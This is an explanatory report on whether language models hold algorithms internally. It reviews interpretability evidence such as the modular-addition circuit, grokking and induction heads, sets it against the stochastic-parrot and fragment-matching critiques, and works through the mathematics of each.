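# Can a language model represent an algorithm, and what would count as evidence that it does?

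## Transformers, algorithms and three ways a model could have one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. During training, the network predicts the next piece of text across a huge corpus, and an automatic method adjusts its internal numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic into it. Yet language models add numbers, sort lists and work out what a short program will print. People do these things by following algorithms, which are finite procedures with intermediate values that give the right output for an open-ended class of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a model that learned only by prediction holds such procedures or reaches the same answers by other means.

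### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. A model might split the input "36+59=" into the four tokens "36", "+", "59" and "=". A learned table, called the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model then passes the four vectors, one per position, through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

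Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total at each position is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. What one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so it works somewhat like memory.

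Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the "=" position assigns a share to every position up to and including its own, with the shares summing to one, and then collects a blend of what it finds there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head at position *i* adds

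$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the share, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The other kind of component is the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one learned matrix, puts every resulting number through a simple non-linear function *g*, and multiplies by a second learned matrix:

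$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The outputs of *g* are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

At the "=" position, the stream initially contains no information about 36 or 59. Attention heads have to copy that information from earlier positions. An MLP layer can then combine the two numbers, and later layers can refine the result. If the model gets the sum right, the token "95" ends up with the highest score. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token. To produce longer text, the model appends that token to its input and runs again.

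The learned matrices are the model's weights, and they are the same for every input. The vectors, shares and neuron values are activations, which the model computes anew for each input. (The literature calls the shares "attention weights", but they are activations because they change with the input.) If a model has a procedure for addition, the procedure must be in the weights, while the carried 1 from 6+9, if there is one, must be in the activations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. So a carry that one layer computes and a later layer uses must pass through the stream.

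Because every component acts by addition, the final scores are a sum with one term per component. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Ferrando and colleagues write it as

$$\text{scores} = \Big(x^{0} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big) W_U$$

with $x^0$ for the embedding and $W_U$ for the unembedding. This makes one kind of experiment easy. A researcher can strike a term from the sum and see what happens to the answer, which is called ablation: removing or neutralising a part of the model to find out what it contributes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a plain recipe. Multiply each component's output by a gate that is normally 1, set the gate to 0 for the component under study, and leave all the weights alone. As a control, the same work ablates components picked at random from outside the twenty that rank highest on its measure, since removing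 almost anything might do some damage.

Removing a head also alters the stream that the components above it read. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) therefore describes a less disruptive variant. The researchers run the input through the intact model and record where every head attends, then run it again without the chosen head while holding all attention shares at their recorded values. The two methods gave similar results in their case. Both methods show that a part matters, but not what it does. For example, a head that only copies "59" to the last position is as necessary to the sum as the neurons that do the adding.

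### What a system computes and how it computes it

A mathematical function assigns an output to each input. Addition, for example, assigns 95 to the pair 36 and 59. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output. The vision scientist David Marr built this distinction into a scheme of three levels, which people who study language models still use. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, an online course page, summarizes Marr's own example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, with rules such as that the order of the items makes no difference. The algorithmic level is the method of adding the least significant digits first and carrying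 when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm with a completely different implementation.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies the scheme to language models and finds the outer levels well understood. The training objective is next-token prediction, and the hardware multiplies matrices. The middle level remains poorly characterised. This is unusual for engineers, who write the middle level themselves in ordinary software.

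The sum 36+59 shows how much room there is in the middle. Here are three ways to do it.

The first is a lookup table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which has 10,000 entries. Finding 36+59 means reading the entry in row 36, column 59, which is 95. There are no intermediate steps, and no entry helps with any other. The table has no entry for 136+59. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries.

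Column addition, the method taught in school, starts from the right. Six and nine make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, so the answer is 95. This method also needs a table, but only of the hundred sums of two one-digit numbers, which it reuses for each column. It works for numbers of any length.

The third way is to work out the sum's rough size and last digit separately. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Something in the mid-thirties plus something just under sixty is roughly 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95. This method uses no carry and gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. Whether it extends to longer numbers therefore depends on how precise the estimate can be.

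On two-digit numbers, all three methods compute the same function, provided the estimates in the third are good enough, so we can't tell from correct answers alone which method produced them. The methods differ in their intermediate values and in the errors they make when part of the method fails. A column adder that drops its carries gets 36+52 right but gives 85 for 36+59. If the estimate in the third method is six too low, the method gets both sums wrong, giving 78 and 85. Much of the experimental work on language models looks for differences like these, in the answers or inside the network.

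The example also shows that procedures can include stored facts, though people often separate the two too sharply in this debate. Column addition uses a lookup table, and the third method combines one stored fact with an estimate. Finding stored facts in a model therefore does not show that it has no procedure. It matters how the model uses those facts and whether it uses them the same way from one input to the next.

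### Describing, writing out and running internally

Someone who says that a model "has" the algorithm for addition may mean that it can describe the procedure when asked. They may mean that it can carry out the procedure in written steps, reading back each step before it produces the next (a chain of thought). Or they may mean that the procedure runs inside a single forward pass, with intermediate values in the activations and only the answer written out. A model can have one of these abilities without another, so evidence for one is not evidence for another.

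Describing an algorithm is the easiest of the three. Explanations of column addition are common in the training text, and a model can learn to reproduce them like any other text. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly explained how to compare two decimals digit by digit, yet put 9.11 above 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 even got it right when the comparison appeared as a worked example in its own explanation. Zhang concludes that the transformer's design prevents it from executing such procedures reliably. An error on one famous trick question is far too little evidence for that claim, but it is enough to show that a correct description does not guarantee correct execution.

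A model can also use one method and describe another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on this same sum. It answered 95, and when they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The tracing pointed to a method much closer to combining the sum's rough size with its last digit (see the section on how large models add for the evidence). Their explanation is that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learns to add through a separate process that produces no description of the method. A model's report of its own method is therefore weak evidence about what happens in the forward pass.

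Models can do more when they write out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99, then named words from it and asked for the running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason in writing first, managed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. V3 and R1 also differ in their training, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of writing. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) is closer to a clean comparison. Its models had to track the state of a simple machine through a series of actions, and they did badly when one prompt contained two actions in a row. They did much better when they could write down the state after the first action.

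A written procedure still depends on forward passes. When a model writes "6+9=15, carry 1", some pass had to produce the 15, perhaps from a stored table, and some pass had to determine that the tens column comes next. Chain of thought breaks a long computation into short ones and keeps the intermediate values in the text, where later passes can use them. It provides little evidence about whether the model could do the whole computation without the text.

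The steps a model writes also do not always show how it reached its answer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave complete arithmetic procedures to 15 open models, none of them a commercial frontier system. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Among outputs that showed the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct; some models restated the procedure without computing it. For seven of the ten models that usually showed their work, 12% to 20% of the examples had a correct final answer despite a wrong step. Some of these wrong steps may not have affected the answer, since in the harder versions of the task a later step need not use every earlier value. The other cases suggest that the model did not get its answer from the steps it wrote.

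Failure needs the same care. Sinha and colleagues point out that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 69. A model could follow the correct procedure throughout and still fail most long problems through occasional slips. (In their experiments the slips were not independent: a model that had already made errors became more likely to make others.)

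Running a procedure internally is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence has to come from the activations. Lindsey and colleagues give a small example outside arithmetic. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers found activity in the model that corresponded to Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". It seems to have taken two steps within one forward pass, with the state as the intermediate value, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside. A chain of two lookups is far from an algorithm for an open-ended class of inputs, but the experiment provides the kind of evidence that the third meaning requires and that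 asking the model could not have supplied.

### Three views, and where they part

Most of the dispute concerns this internal sense. Some researchers think that training leaves general procedures in the weights and that the forward pass runs them. Others think that models rely on stored patterns and on heuristics, meaning rules that work on some inputs but aren't guaranteed to work on the rest. Still others say the answer depends on what "represent" means, because the same network can pass a loose test and fail a strict one.

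Kelly regards the quarrel between rival accounts of language models, among them the "statistical" one and the one that sees bundles of learned algorithms, as a disagreement about levels of description and not about facts. That seems only partly right here. Whether a carry exists in the activations, and whether changing it changes the answer, are matters of fact. The views part on these questions:

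- How closely must the steps inside a model match the steps of an algorithm before it counts as representing that algorithm?
- Can a transformer hold a procedure for inputs of any length, given that its number of layers is fixed?
- When a model answers correctly on inputs it has never seen, does that point to a procedure, or could enough partial rules do the same?
- If a researcher can read an intermediate value from the activations, does the model itself use that value?
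- When a researcher overwrites the value, does the answer change in the way the algorithm predicts?
- If a large model adds by combining several partial routes, is that combination an algorithm or a collection of heuristics?
- Can anyone recover a whole program from a model's weights, and would it be the only program that fits?

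## The view that language models learn procedures

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. Researchers who think that models learn procedures argue that this objective leaves open how a model makes its predictions, whereas critics sometimes conclude from it that a model can only have learned which tokens tend to follow which. If a web page contains "36+59=", a model that can add will predict the next token at least as well as one that has stored "95" as the usual continuation, and it will do much better on a sum that nobody has written down before. Training should therefore favour a model that can add, provided that training can find one.

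In the best case, according to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that together produce one behaviour. But they hold that a single model contains many kinds of mechanism, from verbatim recall through shallow rules of thumb to general principles, and that researchers should ask which of these handles a given task.

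### Yetman's argument by exclusion

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues by elimination. Any finite function that a system can compute by processing internal representations could also sit in the system as a lookup table, so correct answers alone never rule the table out. But a table returns only what somebody put into it. If a model keeps answering well on inputs that its training data did not contain, it is not reading from a table, and Yetman sees only one serious alternative, which is processing based on representations. A representation here is, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to behave reliably towards it. (Yetman gives four conditions, which the section on what it would mean for a model to represent an algorithm sets out.)

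Most of the evidence for this view comes from two experiments. Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on millions of move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The next moves it predicted were legal up to 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible game tree and tested it on ordinary games, where 99.98% of its moves were legal. Patel and Pavlick gave a pretrained model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random. Next they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on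 this version, even though such pairs are unlikely to exist on the web.

The Othello result is strong evidence against the idea that the model uses a table of memorised games. The colour result is weaker evidence because the model was wrong about two-thirds of the time, but a table of memorised pairs should have done no better than chance after the rotation.

An argument by exclusion depends on a complete list of alternatives, and later in the same paper Yetman adds more. Suppose a driver, Maha, manages to collect her children from school, though she has never driven there from her starting point. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road until she found the school, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. Yetman accepts that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and turns to methods that look inside the model.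 An exhaustive search like trying every road is hard to fit into a forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers, but a rule like the right-turn rule fits easily.

Approximate retrieval is another candidate. Suppose that a translation system stores French words under the letter pairs of their English equivalents, so that *chaton* is stored under the pairs in "kitten" ("ki", "it", "tt", "te" and "en"). The system has no entry for "kitty", but it returns *chaton*, an acceptable translation, because "kitty" shares three of those pairs. Yetman replies that the stored letter pairs are themselves representations, so this is a version of the representational view rather than a rival to it. That is fair under Yetman's definition, but it makes the conclusion much less relevant to whether a model represents an algorithm. The same system would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen"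 shares three pairs with "kitten" too ("ki", "it" and "en"), so we would not credit it with a procedure for translation even though it has representations in Yetman's sense.

So the argument rules out the pure lookup table, and Yetman claims only that models do not always use one. The argument still allows for systems that represent something and generalise a little without running a general algorithm.

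### Why a rule can cost less than its instances

Limited storage is a separate reason to expect models to learn rules. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-type models on random data, which follows no rule, so the models could predict it only by memorizing it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. They mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. A table of all ten-digit sums would be far too big for such a model, but column addition would take up very little space.

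*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares memorising data with learning a rule in terms of description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down. A memoriser's description grows with the amount of data, while a rule's grows only with the complexity of the regularity it captures.

A short description is also a reason to trust a model on new inputs, by a classical argument that *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) sets out. Take a hypothesis that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The chance that it agrees with all of $m$ independent examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $b$ bits one can describe at most $2^b$ hypotheses, so the chance that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is at most

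$$2^{b}(1-\varepsilon)^{m}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, about 69 extra examples make up for each extra bit of description. A short rule that fits a huge number of examples is therefore very unlikely to be badly wrong. There is no such assurance for a lookup table, because each new example adds several bits to its description. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the examples, so two-digit examples give no assurance about ten-digit sums.

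When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random data, the models memorised until they reached capacity. They then held less information about individual passages and began to learn reusable patterns, as the compression argument predicts.

But a reusable pattern need not be an algorithm. Compression favours whatever shortens the description of the training text. Long sums are rare in that text, so a rule that works only for common sums might save more bits than column addition. The argument is therefore a reason to expect regularities of some kind, but not necessarily a general procedure.

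Limited capacity also can't fully explain why networks learn procedures. Many networks have enough capacity to memorise their entire training set but generalise anyway, an old puzzle that *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) takes as its starting point. The best-understood learned algorithm comes from such a network.

### Addition modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 80 + 50 is 130, so the answer is 17. Each number was one token, so the network had no digits to work with. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

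The network had about 227,000 weights, and the complete table of answers takes up roughly 87,000 bits, so it had more than enough capacity to memorise the table. It nevertheless learned to answer almost perfectly on pairs it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method it used, which has four steps.

The network first places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called a frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 takes exactly $k$ full turns, so numbers with the same remainder when divided by 113, such as 17 and 130, land on the same point. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of the angle for each of the two inputs.

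The attention and MLP layers then add the angles. Write $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two input angles. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of their sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Next, the network scores every candidate answer $c$ from 0 to 112 by how close its own angle, $\gamma = w_k c$, lies to that combined angle:

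$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

The values $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ for each candidate are the same for every input, so they can be stored in the weights, and the output matrices only have to multiply and add. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network then adds the scores from several frequencies.

Take 80+50 with $k=14$, where each step of one is a turn of 44.6°. The number 80 lands at 328.1°, with cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53. The number 50 lands at 70.1°, with cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94. The identities give

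$$\cos: \; 0.85 \times 0.34 + 0.53 \times 0.94 = 0.79$$

$$\sin: \; -0.53 \times 0.34 + 0.85 \times 0.94 = 0.62$$

This point is at 38.2°, the same angle as 17, so 17 scores 1. But 25 is at 35.0° and scores 0.998, so with one frequency the right answer scores only 0.002 higher than a wrong one.

This is why the network needs several frequencies. It used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Candidates that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so their scores don't all stay high. The totals below give each frequency equal weight, although the trained network weights them somewhat unequally.

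| Candidate answer | Score from frequency 14 | Total from all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

None of the 112 wrong answers has a higher total than 33 does, so the correct answer now wins by a wide margin.

Nanda and colleagues support this account with evidence from the weights, the activations and ablations. They broke the embedding matrix into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its size.

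Some directions in the MLP layer's activations had values that followed $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta)$. The formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency.

They then deleted frequencies from the scores. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Deleting any other frequency did not raise the loss, and deleting everything except the five cut it by 70%. When they replaced the values of the 433 neurons with those the formulas predicted, accuracy did not change.

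Few claims about a network's internal method have such complete support. Besides the ablations, there is evidence from the weights and activations, which contain the intermediate values that the algorithm requires. The fit is approximate, since 79 neurons follow the formulas less closely. The result also shows that searching a model for a familiar method can miss the one it uses. This network has no digits and no carry, so a search for the school method would have found nothing.

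Something similar happened with networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime. Researchers saw a jumble of frequencies in them and took the method to be less orderly than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the use of the wrong mathematical tool. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents shows that it converts multiplication into addition and then uses much the same method as for addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings can produce other circuits for modular addition itself. The section on recovering a whole program discusses this problem.

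Supporters of the view have good reason to treat the network as an existence proof, because training found a multi-step algorithm that nobody had programmed. However, the network accepts only 113 numbers, so the proof is limited to a fixed set of inputs. It shows that a transformer can learn one computation that thousands of inputs share, but provides no evidence about inputs of growing length.

### The late switch from memorising to generalising

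The network took a long time to learn the algorithm. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but it kept failing on the test pairs for thousands of passes through the data. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern, which they called grokking, in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after leaving for a vacation without stopping a training run.

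The improvement looks sudden if you only measure the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues could also track it inside the network, because they knew which five frequencies the final network would use. At each stage of training, they computed the loss with only those frequencies left in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network got better at the training pairs even with the five frequencies deleted, so it was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, deleting them did increasing damage, and the network performed better and better using only those five. The trigonometric circuit was growing, although the test results had not yet changed. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised answers faded, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The test results therefore jumped late in a gradual process,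 when the network lost what it had memorised.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the researchers added to the training, pushed the network to drop the memorised answers. The trigonometric circuit solved the task with smaller weights than those answers required. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the process as a competition between a memorising and a generalising family of circuits. Part of the compression argument therefore still holds, because although the network had room for the whole table, storing it incurred a larger penalty than using the circuit.

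The relative speed of memorising and generalising also matters. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size, they measured how long a network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise the same amount of random data. Some smaller networks generalised without delay, even though they had the capacity to memorise the training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and above a certain size they memorised first and generalised later. That size roughly tracked the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, with a consistent offset.

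A network with spare capacity may still learn the rule first, because the rule is quicker to learn. This finding is hard to extend to large language models. Song and Ye timed memorisation on data that filled at most about half of a network's estimated capacity, whereas a large model's training text exceeds its capacity many times over.

### Induction heads: a copying procedure in language models

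Supporters of the view also point to induction heads as a learned procedure in models that, unlike the modular network, were trained on ordinary text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before and A appears again, they make the model more likely to predict B next. Elhage and colleagues first worked out the mechanism in small two-layer models.

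Suppose that a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. (Assume that each word is one token.) The procedure has two steps:

1. At the position of "Dursley", an attention head in an early layer copies information from the token just before. The residual stream there now holds "Dursley" together with a record that "Mrs" preceded it. This is the previous-token head.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the present token. The match leads it to "Dursley", which it copies, raising the score of "Dursley" as the next token. This is the induction head.

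Step 2 uses the record from step 1 as an intermediate value. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because a head compares only what is in the stream at two positions, and without an earlier layer the stream at "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models relied on something close to lookup tables of token triples, in which two of the tokens make the third more likely. They compared the two-layer mechanism to a computer program running an algorithm.

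In the best test of induction heads, researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Word statistics don't help with random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of induction heads on this test and stresses that the rule applies whatever A and B are. In this respect, induction heads come closer than the modular network to an algorithm for an open-ended class of inputs.

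Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short window early in training. During that window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which here means predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform the match, one-layer models improved in the same way. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

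Their boldest hypothesis is that induction heads produce most of the in-context learning in large models as well. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is only correlational, because they did no ablations on their full-scale models. In the 13-billion-weight model, they found heads that passed the random-copy test and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language when the text contained a translation, so it apparently matched similar tokens as well as identical ones.

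Later ablations confirm that induction heads matter in mid-sized models but cast doubt on the idea that they alone account for most of the behavior. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing more than three induction heads effectively disabled the detection of surface patterns, but the model could partly compensate when the repetition was in meaning.

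Other components also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the strongest induction head with the MLP layer at the same depth in eight small models, and found that removing the MLP layer damaged copying about as much as removing the head, or more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that predicting late tokens in a text depended more on induction heads, while learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depended more on function-vector heads, which pass on a compact code for the task. Learning from examples is closer to what people usually mean by in-context learning.

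Copying what came after the last "Mrs" is also a very short procedure. That models trained on text have learned it does not show that they have learned longer ones, such as column addition. The modular network did learn something longer, but under conditions that no language model meets. It worked through the same 3,830 sums up to 40,000 times, and no other task competed for its weights. (Large language models do show signs of adding with angles; see the section on how they add two numbers.)

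The evidence also has a selection problem. Researchers could work out these two mechanisms because modular addition has a tidy mathematical structure and copying has an obvious test. Since the two are not a random sample of what models can do, they cannot show what share of a large model's answers comes from procedures, or whether procedures become more common as models grow.

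## The view that they rely on stored patterns and heuristics

The opposing view starts from the mistakes models make. A person who has learned to multiply two-digit numbers on paper can also multiply four-digit ones, only more slowly, but language models have often done well on the problem sizes in their training data and badly on slightly larger ones. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, attribute this to shortcut learning, in which pattern matching gives quick, correct answers when the training data contains similar patterns but fails on unusual or more complex problems. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) goes further, describing the models' reasoning as limited to "the probabilistic repetition of word sequences", and uses multiplication as a representative test.

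### Three claims behind "stochastic parrot"

People who hold this view often call language models stochastic parrots. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. The paper is mainly about the social and environmental harms of large models. People now use the phrase for at least three separate claims.

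One argument is that text alone cannot teach meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey. The paper imagines an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when an islander with a few sticks asks for help against a bear, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with things.

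Even if this argument is right, it has little bearing on algorithms. A cash register adds prices without any connection to the goods, and column addition needs only rules for handling digits. Bender and Koller applied their argument to arithmetic once, in an appendix. GPT-2, a 2019 model, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained only on text could. That prediction was wrong, and even small models can now multiply two-digit numbers, though unreliably.

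Another claim is that a model's outputs only recombine text it has seen. Yetman points out that this could describe the task or the algorithm. As a description of the task it is trivial, since every output consists of familiar tokens, as does a column adder's. As a claim about the algorithm, it means that the model draws its answers from a stored table, and the results on new inputs in the previous section count against this. But a model could recombine something between single tokens and whole answers, such as pieces of computations.

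For this report, the view's most important claim is that no general procedure underlies a model's answers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite tests in which models lost their apparent understanding once researchers removed misleading cues from the data. Bender and Koller describe two such tests of BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT's accuracy on a benchmark about arguments fell to chance when researchers added versions of the problems with one part negated. In the other test, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it relied on the words they shared. By that rule, "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the lawyer". On a dataset full of such misleading pairs, BERT scored well below chance.

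*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) replies, much as supporters of the procedural view do, that a model may form representations in order to predict the next word. This reply doesn't address the BERT results, which concern what one model actually learned.

### Matching fragments of computations

Dziri and colleagues tested the claim on multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. They wrote each problem as a computation graph, in which every node holds a value and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the school method gives these steps:

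1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34.
3. Putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent values, which here runs through 63, the carried 6 and 34 to 343. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right and GPT-4 got 59%. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with numbers of up to four digits. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on written-out steps.

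They proposed that the models match fragments of a problem's graph to fragments from training. If "7 × 9 = 63, carry 6" appears often in training, a model can reuse it in 7 × 49 without having learned multiplication in general. To test this, they counted how often each value in a model's written work, together with everything it depended on, occurred in the training data. These fragments occurred there much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

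That result fits their proposal, but it would also fit a model that had learned the school method imperfectly, since practice on a step should make any learner more reliable at it. The school method itself reuses fragments, the products of single digits. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations and acknowledge that they could establish only correlations for the written steps.

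They also sorted the mistakes into types, including local errors, where the model performs a step wrongly on correct values, and propagation errors, where it performs a step correctly on values that an earlier mistake made wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, which they took as a sign that the models had memorised single steps but could not combine them. But occasional slips in a correct procedure would produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't favour their explanation.

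In their most telling result, the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data in that test. Of the correct final answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the written steps, so the model can't have obtained them just by following those steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had memorised many of the products, but there are 810,000 products of this size, and few can be common on the web. The model may instead have computed the answers using steps it did not write down.

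They also looked for grokking, the late switch to generalising seen in the modular-addition network. They trained GPT-3 for about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems. This is weak evidence that no such switch would come, because the modular network needed around 10,000 passes and never had to handle larger numbers.

### Multiplication in 2026

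Some recent papers still rely on results from that period. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Faith and Fate* for the claim that performance falls systematically as reasoning chains get longer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) relies on a 2023 study when it describes exact arithmetic on long numbers as brittle.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that commercial models have since become better at arithmetic and often use a tool for large calculations, though they still make mistakes. It also reports that language models have resolved open research problems and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. *Faith and Fate* suggested that transformers might be inherently limited in long chains of reasoning, which was too pessimistic as a forecast of what systems built on transformers could achieve. But today's systems can write out long chains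 of steps and use tools, so their success doesn't show what happens inside a forward pass.

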